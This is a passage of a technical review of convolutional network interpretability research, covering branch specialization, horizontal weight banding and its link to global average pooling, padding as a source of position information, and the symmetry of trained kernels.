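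*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper on the same method, cited by Voss and colleagues, concludes that trained networks are "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Filan and colleagues also found no significant division into just two groups in fully connected networks trained on pictures of digits or clothes. Those pictures have no colour, so this result is only weak evidence against the colour hypothesis. The ImageNet results provide only weak support for the hypothesis, because Filan and colleagues did not check which features the groups contained.

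One of their experiments bears on the feedback loop. Before training, they assigned the hidden units to ten random groups, then multiplied the weights within groups by 4.6 and those between groups by 0.6. Fully connected networks kept some of this division after training and lost no accuracy. Convolutional networks, which started with a weaker division, kept much less of it. A strong feedback loop should preserve or amplify the initial division. But the groups did not correspond to types of feature, and units in different groups were still connected, unlike units in separate branches.

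Weights alone also do not show what a group does, so *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) looks for modules by their function, using adjustable masks over the weights.

### When the task has separable parts

If branches expose a division, it may come from the task. Filan and colleagues tested this by placing two digits side by side in each image. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were independent and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could process the halves separately before combining them. The networks trained on the second task separated better, relative to shuffled copies, than those trained on the first.

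Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, built small networks from separate modules. They found that this structure does not generally guarantee that the modules specialize in different functions, and that specialization appears only when the features of the environment are meaningfully separable. A 2023 version of the paper makes an exception for extreme degrees of separation between modules. Colour and fine black-and-white detail may be separable in this sense, but they used a simple artificial task, not photographs.

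*What Matters in Branch Specialization?* (2021) shows that a branch's design can determine which part of a task it learns. The researchers trained networks with one convolutional branch and one fully connected branch to report the angle of the stripes and the average colour in images of striped Gabor patches. When they silenced one branch at a time after training, they found that the convolutional branch had learned the angle and the fully connected branch the colour in all ten runs. The error for the angle was 0.007 both for the whole network and for the convolutional branch alone. With only the fully connected branch, it was 0.337, the same as with no branch at all.

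Two identical convolutional branches, trained to output angle and size, also specialized in five runs, though less completely. The average error for the angle was 0.05 using one branch alone and 0.27 using only the other. These results fit AlexNet, where the same division appears but either half can become the colour half. They also fit the suspicion that larger kernels help explain why curve features form in the 5x5 branch of InceptionV1.

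Specialization also depended on how often training switched between the two tasks. The branches specialized when it switched after every pass through the data, but both branches contributed to both tasks when it switched after every ten. The whole network's error for the angle also rose from 0.007 to 0.084 with less frequent switching, so the weaker specialization may partly reflect poorer learning.

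### Residual blocks as parallel branches

Few recent architectures have explicit branches, but many have residual blocks, which add their output to their input. Two blocks with functions g and h therefore turn x into

x + g(x) + h(x + g(x)).

If g(x) is small, h(x + g(x)) is close to h(x), so the total x + g(x) + h(x + g(x)) is close to x + g(x) + h(x), in which g and h act on x in parallel. For example, if each function multiplies its input by 0.1, the exact result is 1.21x and the parallel approximation is 1.2x. The approximation gets worse as g and h make larger changes.

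This may be why, in very deep networks such as ResNet-152, Voss and colleagues typically see residual blocks specialize. They suggest that a block's exact position matters less in these networks, so its role as a branch becomes more important than its place in the sequence. They give no examples of specialized blocks, so this claim has much weaker support than their findings on InceptionV1.

They also see a practical advantage in residual networks. Separate branches save weights, but mixing their outputs takes many weights again. In a residual network, every block reads from a shared running sum and adds its output to it, so the sum mixes the outputs. They therefore expect the units inside blocks to be easier to interpret than the running sum, which should be unusually polysemantic because all blocks use it.

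### Colour and orientation stripes in the brain

The visual cortex of primates has a similar division. In V2, an early visual area, one type of stripe responds to orientation or brightness, and another contains colour-selective neurons. Voss and colleagues credit the comparison to Patrick Mineault and say that, without expertise in neuroscience, they are unsure how useful it is.

Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, write in a comment published with the article that they are most struck by specialization emerging without branch-specific rules. Many neuroscientists, they say, would expect each area of the neocortex to need its own developmental mechanism. If the networks are a good guide to the brain, the critical step could instead be separating the pathways, after which learning would make them specialize. Their main example is the brain's two visual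 streams, a ventral one that identifies objects and a dorsal one that represents where they are.

Nolan and Hawes also point to major differences between the brain and these networks. How neurons respond to input is finely tuned and varies between circuits and even within them, whereas all units in these networks follow the same rule. They ask whether such tuning would improve artificial networks, and propose comparing manipulations of branched networks with similar manipulations in animals.

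*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) models experiments from the 1970s in which researchers blocked vision in one of an animal's eyes and damaged a small region of the other. The model represents each eye as a linear pathway, temporarily blocks one pathway, and permanently removes a single feature from the other. Competition between the pathways matched the pattern in the animal studies. This makes competition during learning a plausible cause of specialization in the brain, but it does not show that the stripes of V2 form this way. Networks and primates both process natural scenes, so the statistics of those scenes could produce a similar division through different learning mechanisms.

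## What are the horizontal bands in the last layer, and what makes them appear?

Weight banding is a pattern of horizontal stripes in the kernels of the last convolutional layer, seen in several image classifiers. Each kernel has one mixture of input channels in its upper rows and different mixtures further down. Ludwig Schubert, a member of the OpenAI team, found the stripes by accident and took them for a bug. Michael Petrov then varied the design and training of a small network to find out when the stripes form, and *Weight Banding* reports the results.

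### Making the bands visible

A unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG19 has a 3x3 kernel for each of 512 input channels, or 4,608 weights. That is too many kernels to take in at once, so the researchers use non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to combine the channels into a few groups.

Let w(x, y, c) be the weight in column x and row y of the kernel for input channel c. With three factors, NMF approximates a unit's weights as

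w(x, y, c) ≈ p₁(x, y) q₁(c) + p₂(x, y) q₂(c) + p₃(x, y) q₃(c).

Each q describes a group of channels by listing how much each channel contributes to it. Each p is a grid the size of the kernel that gives the group's weight at every position. The numbers in q cannot be negative, so a group only adds channels together. *Visualizing Weights* recommends a one-sided version that restricts only q, so the grids can include inhibition as well as excitation. The three grids become the red, green and blue parts of one small picture.

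Suppose a unit has 3x3 kernels for four channels, which respond to clear sky, clouds, grass and sand. Each kernel's three columns are identical, so we can list its weights as three numbers, one per row.

| Kernel row | Clear sky | Clouds | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Two factors reproduce these 36 weights exactly. The first group is (2, 1, 0, 0), and the rows of its grid are 1, 0.5 and 0 from top to bottom. The second group is (0, 0, 2, 1), and the rows of its grid are 0, 0.5 and 1. With the first grid shown in red and the second in green, the picture has red, dark yellow and green stripes from top to bottom.

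The colour given to each factor is arbitrary, so Petrov and his colleagues use a rule of thumb to keep the colours consistent across units. But they factorize each unit separately, so the red group in one unit may not contain the same channels as the red group in another. The pictures therefore show how a kernel is laid out, but not what it detects. With only three factors, they also show just the broadest patterns and could miss a few channels with a different layout.

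In such pictures, the 5x5 kernels of mixed4d have spatial structure but no layout common to all units. The 5x5 kernels of mixed5b, the last block of InceptionV1, all have horizontal bands, though some units have extra weight in the centre of the middle band.

Uniform rows limit what a unit can respond to. If the weights in a row are all equal, w depends only on the row and the channel, and the sum for a window three columns wide becomes

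Σ w(y, c) × [a(1, y, c) + a(2, y, c) + a(3, y, c)],

taken over all rows y and channels c, where a is the activation. Moving a patch of sky sideways within the window leaves the sum unchanged, while moving it from the top row to the bottom row changes it. The unit can thus register that sky is above grass. It cannot register how high in the picture they are, because the same kernel applies at every position.

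*Weight Banding* opens by claiming that the bands appear in any convolutional network trained on ImageNet, but its evidence is narrower. Petrov and his colleagues show bands in the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, but they found none in AlexNet. They connect this difference with how each network turns the output of its last convolution into class scores.

### What averaging erases

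Early convolutional classifiers flattened the last feature maps into one list and gave every entry its own weights. *Network In Network* (2013) replaced this step with global average pooling, which reduces each map to its mean. The paper describes pooling as an advantage because it "sums out the spatial information", so the classifier depends less on where an object is. *Wise-SrNet* (2021) treats the same loss as a weakness that grows with map size, because averaging discards the arrangement of 49 values in a 7x7 map and of 256 values in a 16x16 map.

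Petrov and his colleagues suggest that banded kernels are a learned way to save some of this information before pooling removes it.

In a column of four positions with sky in the upper half and grass in the lower half, the sky channel, from top to bottom, is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the grass channel is (0, 0, 1, 1). Both have a mean of 0.5. If the scene is turned upside down, the channels swap values and both means are still 0.5. A classifier that receives only these means cannot distinguish the two scenes.

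Now let the network have one more unit before the pooling, which computes

u(p) = ReLU(sky(p − 1) + grass(p + 1) − 1)

at position p. This unit has a banded kernel, with a weight of 1 for sky in the row above and for grass in the row below. Beyond the ends of the column, the values are zero.

| Position | Sky over grass, sum | After ReLU | Grass over sky, sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
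| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

After ReLU, the mean is 0.5 for the ordinary scene and 0 for the upside-down one, so the order survives the pooling.

The means also differ before ReLU, but only because the kernel covers zeros outside the scene at the ends of the column. If we add an empty position at the top and another at the bottom, the sums average −1/3 for both scenes, and the means differ only after ReLU, when they are 1/3 and 0.

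This holds in general, because the average of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the averages. Away from the borders, a unit without ReLU has the mean

Σ W(c) m(c) + b,

where m(c) is the mean of channel c, W(c) is the total of all weights in its kernel and b is the bias. The position of a weight within the kernel no longer matters, so a banded kernel gives the same result as a uniform one with the same total. ReLU prevents this because it acts at each position before the averaging, and turns a −1 in one place into 0 instead of letting it cancel a 1 elsewhere. Applying ReLU after the pooling would be too late, since by then both scenes have become the pair 0.5 and 0.5.

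*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) makes a closely related point about whole classifiers. When a linear layer follows the pooling, the image's score for a class equals the average of the scores that layer would give at each position. Any evidence about how things are arranged must therefore already be present at single positions of the last map, and the last convolution is the last layer that can compare positions.

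A fully connected layer without pooling can use the vertical order in another way. It can give sky the weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and grass the weights (−1, −1, 1, 1). The score is then 4 for sky over grass and −4 for grass over sky, without a banded kernel or ReLU. AlexNet seems to work somewhat like this. Petrov and colleagues report that the weights in the fully connected layer after its last convolution vary strongly with height in the image. So AlexNet also uses vertical position, but in that layer rather than in the last convolution.

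The fully connected weights depend on absolute height, whereas the banded unit depends only on what is next to what. If the scene in the longer column moves up by one position, the banded unit's mean is still 1/3. Bands can thus preserve vertical order while keeping the tolerance to shifts for which *Network In Network* recommends pooling.

Vertical order is probably more useful than horizontal order, since left and right are almost interchangeable in photographs. However, this doesn't fully explain why the rows are so uniform. Uniform rows make horizontal distance irrelevant, but a mirror-symmetric kernel can still have most of its weight in the middle column or at both sides.

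Vertical order also matters earlier in the network. For example, the car detector in mixed4c responds to windows above wheels, although its layer has no bands. The last layer is unusual because the same vertical arrangement dominates many of its units.

### Experiments on a simplified network

To find out which parts of the design produce the bands, Petrov built a network simple enough to change one part at a time. It has six groups of convolutions, separated by L2 pooling, which combines the squares of the values in each window instead of taking the largest value. Global average pooling then reduces the final 7x7 maps to 512 numbers, and a fully connected layer turns these into 1,001 class scores. He trained it for 90 passes through ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. The bands formed reliably in the last convolutional layer, 5b, and usually in the two layers before it.

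In the first experiment, rotating all training images by 90 degrees made the bands vertical. This shows that the direction of the bands comes from the images, and it rules out a software fault or a numerical effect tied to one axis of the grid.

However, the rotation experiment provides little evidence about the purpose of the bands. If the network treats both axes alike, kernels rotated by 90 degrees fit the rotated photographs exactly as well as the original kernels fit the upright ones. Any pattern that training derives from the images should rotate with them, whatever its function. *Weight Banding* accordingly introduces the experiment as a sanity check.

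The more important test was removing the global average pooling, so that the fully connected layer received all 49 positions of every channel. The bands disappeared from 5b. The number of weights in the fully connected layer rose from about half a million (512 × 1,001) to about 25 million, and the network overfitted, fitting its training images much better than new ones.

The mathematics of training suggests why pooling could have this effect. With pooling, the score for a class is

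Σ v(c) × (1/49) Σ a(p, c),

where v(c) is the class's weight for channel c and the second sum runs over the 49 positions p. Its derivative with respect to a single activation a(p, c) is v(c)/49, whatever the position. For a given class, training therefore pushes a unit's response in the same direction at the top of the image as at the bottom. The unit's average can depend on vertical order only if its response at each position depends on what is above and below. Without pooling, each position has its own weight v(p, c), and training can treat the top and bottom of the image differently even if the kernel has no bands.

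However, the model without pooling also had 49 times as many weights in its last layer, and it overfitted. The overfitting, rather than access to positions, might have changed the kernels. Comparing the two models earlier in training, before the overfitting began, would help separate these explanations.

In a third version, between these extremes, Petrov averaged each row of the final map but kept the seven rows separate, so the fully connected layer had information about height but not horizontal position. This layer had seven times as many weights as the original. The bands again disappeared from 5b, as the hypothesis predicts for a network that can compare rows after the convolutions. But layer 5a, one step earlier, had clear bands similar to those normally found in 5b. Petrov and his colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

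One possible reason is that absolute height is not enough to recognize an object. Windows above wheels indicate a car anywhere in the picture, and a layer with separate weights for every row would have to learn this separately for each height. Bands in 5a could capture this relative position at all heights. By the same reasoning, the version without any pooling should also have bands in 5a. Petrov and his colleagues describe that model as having no banding, but they show only its 5b layer. The result with averaged rows therefore remains puzzling under the hypothesis, even though it fits the prediction for the last layer.

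Petrov also tried several further changes to the simplified network, and the bands persisted in all of them.

### Three standard networks and one exception

Because the simplified network might have had peculiarities of its own, Petrov and his colleagues also trained InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 from scratch. Each had an ordinary version, a version trained on rotated images and a version without the pooling before the fully connected part. They examined the 5x5 kernels of the last block in InceptionV1 and the last 3x3 layer in the other two.

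Rotating the images also rotated the bands in all three networks. Removing the pooling eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, so the result probably doesn't depend on the simplified design. In VGG19, the bands remained and the kernels looked about the same.

This exception is serious because VGG19 does not normally have global average pooling. In its original design, the last convolution is followed by a max pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each 2x2 window and so reduces a 14x14 map to 7x7. *Mind the Pad* (2020) also describes 2x2 max pooling as characteristic of these networks. The first fully connected layer then has separate weights for all 49 positions. So the ordinary VGG19 gives its fully connected layers as much information about position as the simplified network without pooling does, yet it has bands.

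The contrast with AlexNet, which has no bands, is also less clear than it seems. A caption in *Weight Banding* attributes their absence to the lack of a pooling operation before the fully connected layers. But the original AlexNet does have max pooling there, with 3x3 windows that reduce a 13x13 map to 6x6. VGG19, which has bands, is nearly the same in this respect.

The table compares the networks, using the original designs of AlexNet and VGG19.

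| Network | Step after the last convolution | Positions with their own weights | Bands in the last convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 and ResNet50 | Global average | 1 | Yes |
| The same without pooling | None | 49 | No |
| Simplified network | Global average | 1 | Yes |
| The same with averaged rows | Average of each row | 7 | No, but present in 5a |
| The same without pooling | None | 49 | No |
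| AlexNet | 3x3 max pooling | 36 | No |
| VGG19 | 2x2 max pooling | 49 | Yes |
| VGG19 without pooling | None | 196 | Yes |

Each reading of the hypothesis conflicts with two rows of the table. If bands formed only where global averaging removes position, neither version of VGG19 would have them, but both do. Petrov and his colleagues state the hypothesis more broadly, referring to "various pooling operations". Local max pooling does lose some vertical order, because its output does not indicate which row of the window held the largest value. But if any pooling after the last convolution were enough, AlexNet would have bands, which it does not, and removing the pooling from VGG19 would eliminate them, but they remain.

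The article is not entirely clear about which version of VGG19 was trained. The text mentions removing "the pooling operation", but the figure's label refers to a global average pooling layer. If the VGG19 was modified to use global average pooling, the bands in its ordinary version are no longer surprising, though the version without pooling would still be an exception.

The comparison with AlexNet is weak evidence because the networks differ in many other ways. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, for example, while VGG19 has sixteen. AlexNet's last kernels may function like the middle-layer kernels of deeper networks, which also lack bands. Retraining AlexNet with global average pooling would test whether its kernels can form bands.

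### How far the causal claim holds

The best evidence comes from comparing a network with a modified version of itself. Removing global average pooling eliminated the bands from the last layer in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and the simplified model. Global average pooling is therefore a cause of the bands in these three designs, though the role of overfitting remains somewhat uncertain. Bands can also form without global average pooling, as they do in VGG19.

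The experiments less directly support the claim that the bands preserve spatial information. They show under which conditions the pattern forms, but testing its function would require changing the kernels of a trained network. Researchers could replace every weight in the last layer with the average of its row in one copy of the network, and with the average of its column in another. If the network relies on vertical order, the first change should reduce accuracy only slightly and the second much more. They could also swap the upper and lower halves of test images and compare how much accuracy falls in networks with and without bands.

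*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* finds that the list of channel means still contains information about position, which indirectly supports the idea that a network can carry position through the averaging. Bands could be one source of this information, but padding can also supply it.

Another limitation is that the bands were judged by eye, although Petrov and his colleagues also sorted normalized kernels from their experiments into clusters to compare how common the different types of banding were. A simple score would make the result easier to check in other networks. For each spatial grid, one could calculate the share of the variation in its weights that lies between rows, which would be 1 for perfect horizontal bands and 0 for perfect vertical ones. One could then compare the scores of hundreds of units with those of shuffled kernels.

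Petrov and colleagues leave open whether the bands are good or bad for a network, so they make no recommendation to designers. The bands' dependence on the orientation of the images suggests that they contain useful information. But if the network could pass on position more efficiently, its channels might be free to represent relationships between features instead. Global averaging is nevertheless hard to replace, because the alternative in the simplified network had 25 million more weights and overfitted.

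### Evidence from other studies of kernels

There does not seem to be a published replication of the retraining experiments. Other researchers have measured the symmetry of trained kernels, which is relevant to the hypothesis. If the bands encode vertical order, some weights must differ between top and bottom, because a unit whose kernels were all the same when turned upside down would respond equally to sky over grass and to grass over sky.

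In a thesis on networks such as VGG16 and ResNet50, Frija Altarac reports that early kernels are mostly antisymmetric, with opposite signs on opposite sides, and that kernels become more symmetric with depth. This trend seems to count against the hypothesis but doesn't rule it out, because a kernel can distinguish above from below without being fully antisymmetric. For example, a kernel with the rows 1, 0 and 0 is the sum of equally strong symmetric (0.5, 0, 0.5) and antisymmetric (0.5, 0, −0.5) parts. The last layer may also differ from the overall trend, so it would be useful to measure the antisymmetric part there, separately for the vertical and horizontal directions.

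Alsallakh et al. (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, study the mean kernel of each layer, the average of all its kernels. They link sharp losses of symmetry at certain layers of a ResNet-18 to uneven padding. But mean kernels are a poor way to look for bands, because averaging over the input channels can remove them. In the example with sky, clouds, grass and sand, the four weights add up to 3 in every row, so the mean kernel is 0.75 at all nine positions, even though the unit's weights for sky and grass form perfect bands.

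## How do padding and stride shape the weights and carry position?

The bands may preserve information about position, but a network could also get some of that information from padding. A response in the interior of an image gives no clue to its position. At the border, though, part of the kernel covers padding, and this can change the response.

### How the border gives position away

If a feature map is 1 everywhere and all nine weights of a 3x3 kernel are 1, the output with zero padding is 9 in the interior, 6 along the sides and 4 in the corners. After another such layer, the rim of lower values is two positions wide, and it keeps growing with depth. *Mind the Pad* describes this pattern in a traffic-light detector. For a blank input, the average map was constant after the first layer and differed in a rim one pixel wide after the second. By about the eighth layer, lines were spreading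 inwards. When a clearly visible traffic light lay in the affected band, the detector gave it a score of only 7%, but the score was high after the picture was shifted up or down.

*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) shows that even a very simple network can use the image border to tell where a patch is. A network with a single 5x5 kernel, ReLU and global max pooling was trained to classify whether a patch was at the top left or the bottom right of an image. It made no errors, although global pooling supposedly removes position.

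For example, a row of five pixels has one pixel equal to 1 and the others equal to 0. The kernel has the weights 0, 0, 1, so each output equals the pixel to its right. If the bright pixel is at position 5, the output at position 4 is 1. If it is at position 1, the response would fall at position 0, outside the map, so all outputs are 0. The global maximum is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

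In this example, the map's edge matters more than the zeros around it. Kayhan and van Gemert point out that convolution without padding also reveals position, because kernels cover the outermost pixels less often than others. Circular padding, which continues each side with values from the opposite side, treats all positions equally. With it, the lost response would reappear at position 5, and the maximum would be 1 in both cases.

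To find out how far from the border this works, they surrounded the two possible locations with wider and wider black frames. ResNet-18 could still distinguish them with a frame of 128 pixels on each side, while no pixel in an ordinary 224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from the border. BagNet-33, whose units depend on patches of only 33x33 pixels, failed far from the border. Networks trained for the task could tell the locations apart farthest from the border. Networks with fixed ImageNet weights did better than networks with fixed random weights, so ordinary training on photographs seems to extend the signal's reach.

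### Reading position out of trained classifiers

*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) tested whether position can be read from the hidden layers of classifiers with fixed weights. The researchers trained one additional 3x3 convolution to convert the hidden layers' activations into an image that brightens evenly from left to right, whatever the input photograph shows. The rank correlation with the correct image was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 when the additional layer received only the photograph. Blank black images gave similar results, so the position information did not come only from image content such as sky or grass.

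When Islam and colleagues removed all padding from VGG16, the correlation fell to 0.38. They did not retrain the classifier, so part of the drop may come from general damage to its features. Their test without a classifier avoids this problem. Adding one ring of zeros around the photograph raised the additional layer's score from 0.01 to 0.27, and two rings raised it to 0.40.

Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, identified individual units that detect the border. For each unit, they compared the distribution of responses along each side of the map with the distribution in the interior. They measured the largest gap between the shares of border and interior responses below any given value. This gap ranges from 0 to 1, and they required it to exceed 0.5. To exclude ordinary edge detectors, they also required a gap of more than 0.5 when they compared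 the border responses with only the most extreme interior responses.

In a public version of InceptionV1, 58 units, or 1.7% of those with kernels larger than 1x1, met both conditions. Of these, 31 responded distinctively only at the top or only at the bottom, and six only at the left or only at the right. In ResNet-50, the corresponding numbers were 42 and 18. This vertical preference resembles the bands, although Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues do not make the connection.

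They also tested whether ResNet-50 uses the signal by replacing the zeros with reflected image values for its 81 border units. The average probability of "drum" fell by 9% and that of "cheetah" rose by 10%, while the same change to 81 other units had little effect on most classes. But the predicted class changed in only 67 of the 5,000 most affected photographs, so the border influences this classifier's confidence much more often than its answer.

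### Position after global average pooling

Averaging a channel over the image discards where it responded, but the network can still use different channels for different locations. For example, one channel might respond to dogs in the upper half of the image and another to dogs in the lower half. Their means then indicate which half the dog is in.

In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam and colleagues tested whether position depends on which channels respond. They placed a small photograph in one cell of a black grid and trained a version of ResNet-18 to name the cell. Its last convolution had one channel per cell, and each channel's mean was used directly as the score for that cell. Accuracy was 100% with 9, 25 and 49 cells, but 79%, 38% and 21% when they trained a network with its channels randomly shuffled after pooling. The lower accuracy with shuffling supports the view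 that position depends on which channels respond.

Accuracy was also 100% when they replaced zero padding with reflected or repeated border values, so information about position can come from sources other than zeros, as the five-pixel example suggests. These networks were trained specifically to report location, though, so their perfect scores show that pooling allows this but don't show that an ordinary classifier learns to do it.

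A further experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, with its weights fixed. A 1x1 convolution followed by averaging recovered the location, but the shuffled version failed. Averaging before the convolution would give the same result, so an ordinary classifier's channel means contain information about position.

Experiments with a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, give some evidence that the network uses position information. Islam and his co-authors ranked its 2,048 channels by how much their means changed when the picture was mirrored. Setting the top 500 to zero lowered the overlap between predicted and correct regions from 74.0% to 64.7%, while removing 500 random channels lowered it to 70.5%. Segmentation depends on position more than classification does, and *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), a follow-up to the 2020 study, reports that position information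 can help segmentation but hurt texture recognition.

### Are bands needed to keep position?

*Weight Banding* says that bands preserve "spatial information", which could mean absolute position (where something is in the picture) or relative position (what it is next to). Networks can keep absolute position without bands, through the border and separate channels, and a banded kernel can't detect absolute position away from the border.

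Bands could still help detect relative position, such as sky above grass, though here too a network could manage without them. One channel could respond to sky in the upper half of the image and another to grass in the lower half. Both channels' means would be high for an ordinary landscape and zero for an upside-down one. This method fails for a car whose windows and wheels are both in the lower half, but a banded kernel can detect windows above wheels at any height.

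The hypothesis is therefore more plausible in a narrower form, in which bands are a convenient way to keep vertical order but not the only way to keep position. Retraining the simplified network from the banding experiments with circular padding would help test this. Stronger bands would suggest that they compensate for the missing border signal.

The border units of InceptionV1 do not seem to be the same as its banded units. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues count border units layer by layer, and their percentages match the widths of the Inception branches in order. If the percentages are assigned to the branches this way, mixed5a has 15 border units and mixed5b, where the bands are clearest, has none. However, their test is less reliable on maps as small as 7x7 and covers only units that respond directly to the padding.

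### Why a stride of 2 can make padding uneven

Padding also affects the kernels, especially in layers that halve the resolution. A row of eight values with one zero at each end is ten places long. A kernel three places wide that moves in steps of two covers places 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and 7 to 9, so it uses the zero on the left but never reaches the one on the right. With nine values, the padded row has eleven places and the kernel also covers places 9 to 11, so it uses both zeros.

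The same happens vertically, so on a map with even height and width the kernel covers padding zeros only at the top and left. On a 14x14 map the kernel takes 49 positions, and its top row covers padding at seven of them and its bottom row at none. Each position contributes to a weight's update in proportion to the value the weight covers, so those seven positions contribute nothing to training the top row. The weights on opposite sides of the kernel are therefore trained on different inputs, which makes the average kernel lopsided.

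A standard ResNet halves its maps five times, from 224 to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, so all five downsampling layers receive an even-sized input. A layer uses its padding equally on both sides if i + 2p − k is divisible by the stride s, in the notation of the output-width formula. For this to hold in all five layers, the image must be one pixel larger than a multiple of 32. For example, an input of 225 pixels gives maps of 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8.

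*Mind the Pad* tested this by adding one constant row and column to each training image, on randomly chosen sides. This added no information about the photograph but strongly reduced the asymmetry. Accuracy rose in all five networks by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, for example from 75.65% to 76.01% in ResNet-50. The larger input also increased the final feature map from 7x7 to 8x8, so balanced padding may not be the only reason for the gain.

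Uneven padding might also contribute to the position signal, as *Mind the Pad* notes. It can't be necessary, because Islam and colleagues recovered position from VGG16, whose unpadded 2x2 pooling halves the 224-pixel input evenly each time. Uneven padding might partly explain why their score for ResNet-152 was higher.

It is a poor explanation for the bands, though, because it affects the top and the left equally and so favours neither horizontal nor vertical stripes. VGG19 also has bands, and InceptionV1's only learned layer with a stride of 2 is its first.

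### Measuring the symmetry of a layer

Alsallakh et al. measure such asymmetries using the mean kernel of a layer. For a layer with N units and C input channels, it is

K(x, y) = (1 / NC) Σ W(n, c, x, y),

summed over all units n and channels c. A 3x3 layer with 512 units and 512 input channels has 262,144 kernels, which this reduces to nine numbers.

They compare K with its seven other versions under the symmetries of a square: three rotations and four reflections. They first divide K by its length ‖K‖, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, to get K̂. The score is

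S = 1 − (1/14) Σ ‖T(K̂) − K̂‖,

summed over the seven transformations T. Each distance is between 0 and 2, and S is 1 if all seven versions are identical. The edge kernel with −1, 0, 1 in every row scores 0.31. One reflection leaves it unchanged, but another reflection and the half turn reverse all its signs.

A kernel of random weights scores about 0.4 on average, because each rotation leaves the central weight in place and each reflection leaves three. The average of many random kernels scores no higher, since the score ignores the overall magnitude of the weights. Alsallakh et al. found much higher scores in trained ImageNet classifiers than in a randomly initialized VGG-16, and the trained networks' scores were lowest in the first layer and tended to rise with depth. They conclude that the symmetry emerges during training, but they measured scores only in untrained and trained networks,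 not at any point in between.

The result is related to equivariance. If all the units in two neighbouring layers belong to complete families under quarter turns and the weights follow the rule for equivariant circuits, turning all the kernels by 90 degrees gives the same kernels in a different order, so their mean is unchanged. The reverse is not true. Three small kernels, each with one horizontal stripe of ones, are a counterexample.

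| Kernel | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper stripe | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.47 |
| Middle stripe | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| Lower stripe | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.47 |
| Mean of the three | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.00 |

A layer with these kernels has a perfectly symmetric mean but no vertical stripes, so a high score is not evidence of rotated copies.

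A small shift shared by all weights can also make the score high. Suppose the weights in the layer with 262,144 kernels vary randomly by about 0.1 around an average of −0.01. Individual kernels look random, but averaging them reduces the variation to about 0.0002, so the mean kernel is almost flat and scores about 0.99. Subtracting the average weight before calculating the score would show how much symmetry remains.

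### Does the task determine the symmetry?

Classifiers trained on ImageNet, CIFAR and Places365 consistently had high symmetry scores. A VGG-16 trained on house numbers also did, except in a few layers. A public VGG-16 model for counting heads had clearly less symmetric kernels. Alsallakh et al. suggest that symmetry is useful when rotating an image leaves its label unchanged, and may be less useful for tasks such as recognizing letters.

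Their own examples fit this explanation poorly. The house-number network had high symmetry even though turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, and the head counter had low symmetry even though turning a photograph does not change the number of heads in it. There was only one counting model, so its training or starting weights could also be responsible. Training the same network on both tasks with the same settings would be a better comparison. Alsallakh et al. also observed, without giving figures, that randomly flipping the training images increases symmetry. We would expect this if the mean kernel reflects the directions in the data.

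### Removing the asymmetry

The effect of uneven padding is much clearer. The sharp drops in ResNet-18's score occur mainly at layers with a stride of 2, and VGG networks, which have no such layers, lack them. Alsallakh et al. show four ways to restore the symmetry in ResNet-50:

- training on 225x225 images;
- partial convolution, which treats places outside the image as missing and scales up the sum of the rest;
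- spatially balanced pooling;
- anti-aliasing, which blurs a map before reducing its resolution.

With partial convolution, a 3x3 kernel in a corner has four of its nine positions inside the image, so the layer multiplies the weighted sum by 9/4. If every input value and weight is 1, the corner output is 4 × 9/4 = 9, the same as in the interior. Reflected and circular padding also reduce the asymmetry because they fill the border with realistic values. However, zero padding can make training and use up to 50% faster than these alternatives, and circular padding can create a sudden break where opposite sides of a photograph meet.

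Alsallakh et al. tested partial convolution in a segmentation network built on ResNet-50. Flip consistency is the share of pixels that receive the same label when the network processes a mirrored image and the result is mirrored back. With partial convolution, it rose from 91.42% to 93.61%. Shift consistency, the same measure for shifted images, rose from 95.42% to 98.06%. The share of inconsistent pixels therefore fell by about a quarter for flips and by more than half for shifts. The overlap between predicted and correct regions barely changed, from 60.5% to 60.7%.

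Both networks were trained with random flips and crops, so the difference does not come from augmenting only one of them. But partial convolution also removes the zeros that mark the border, which should make the labels depend less on position. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of more symmetric weights. Retraining with zero padding and an image size that keeps the padding even would come closer to separating the two. The comparison also uses only one retrained network and one downloaded baseline, with no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

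### Symmetry and spare capacity

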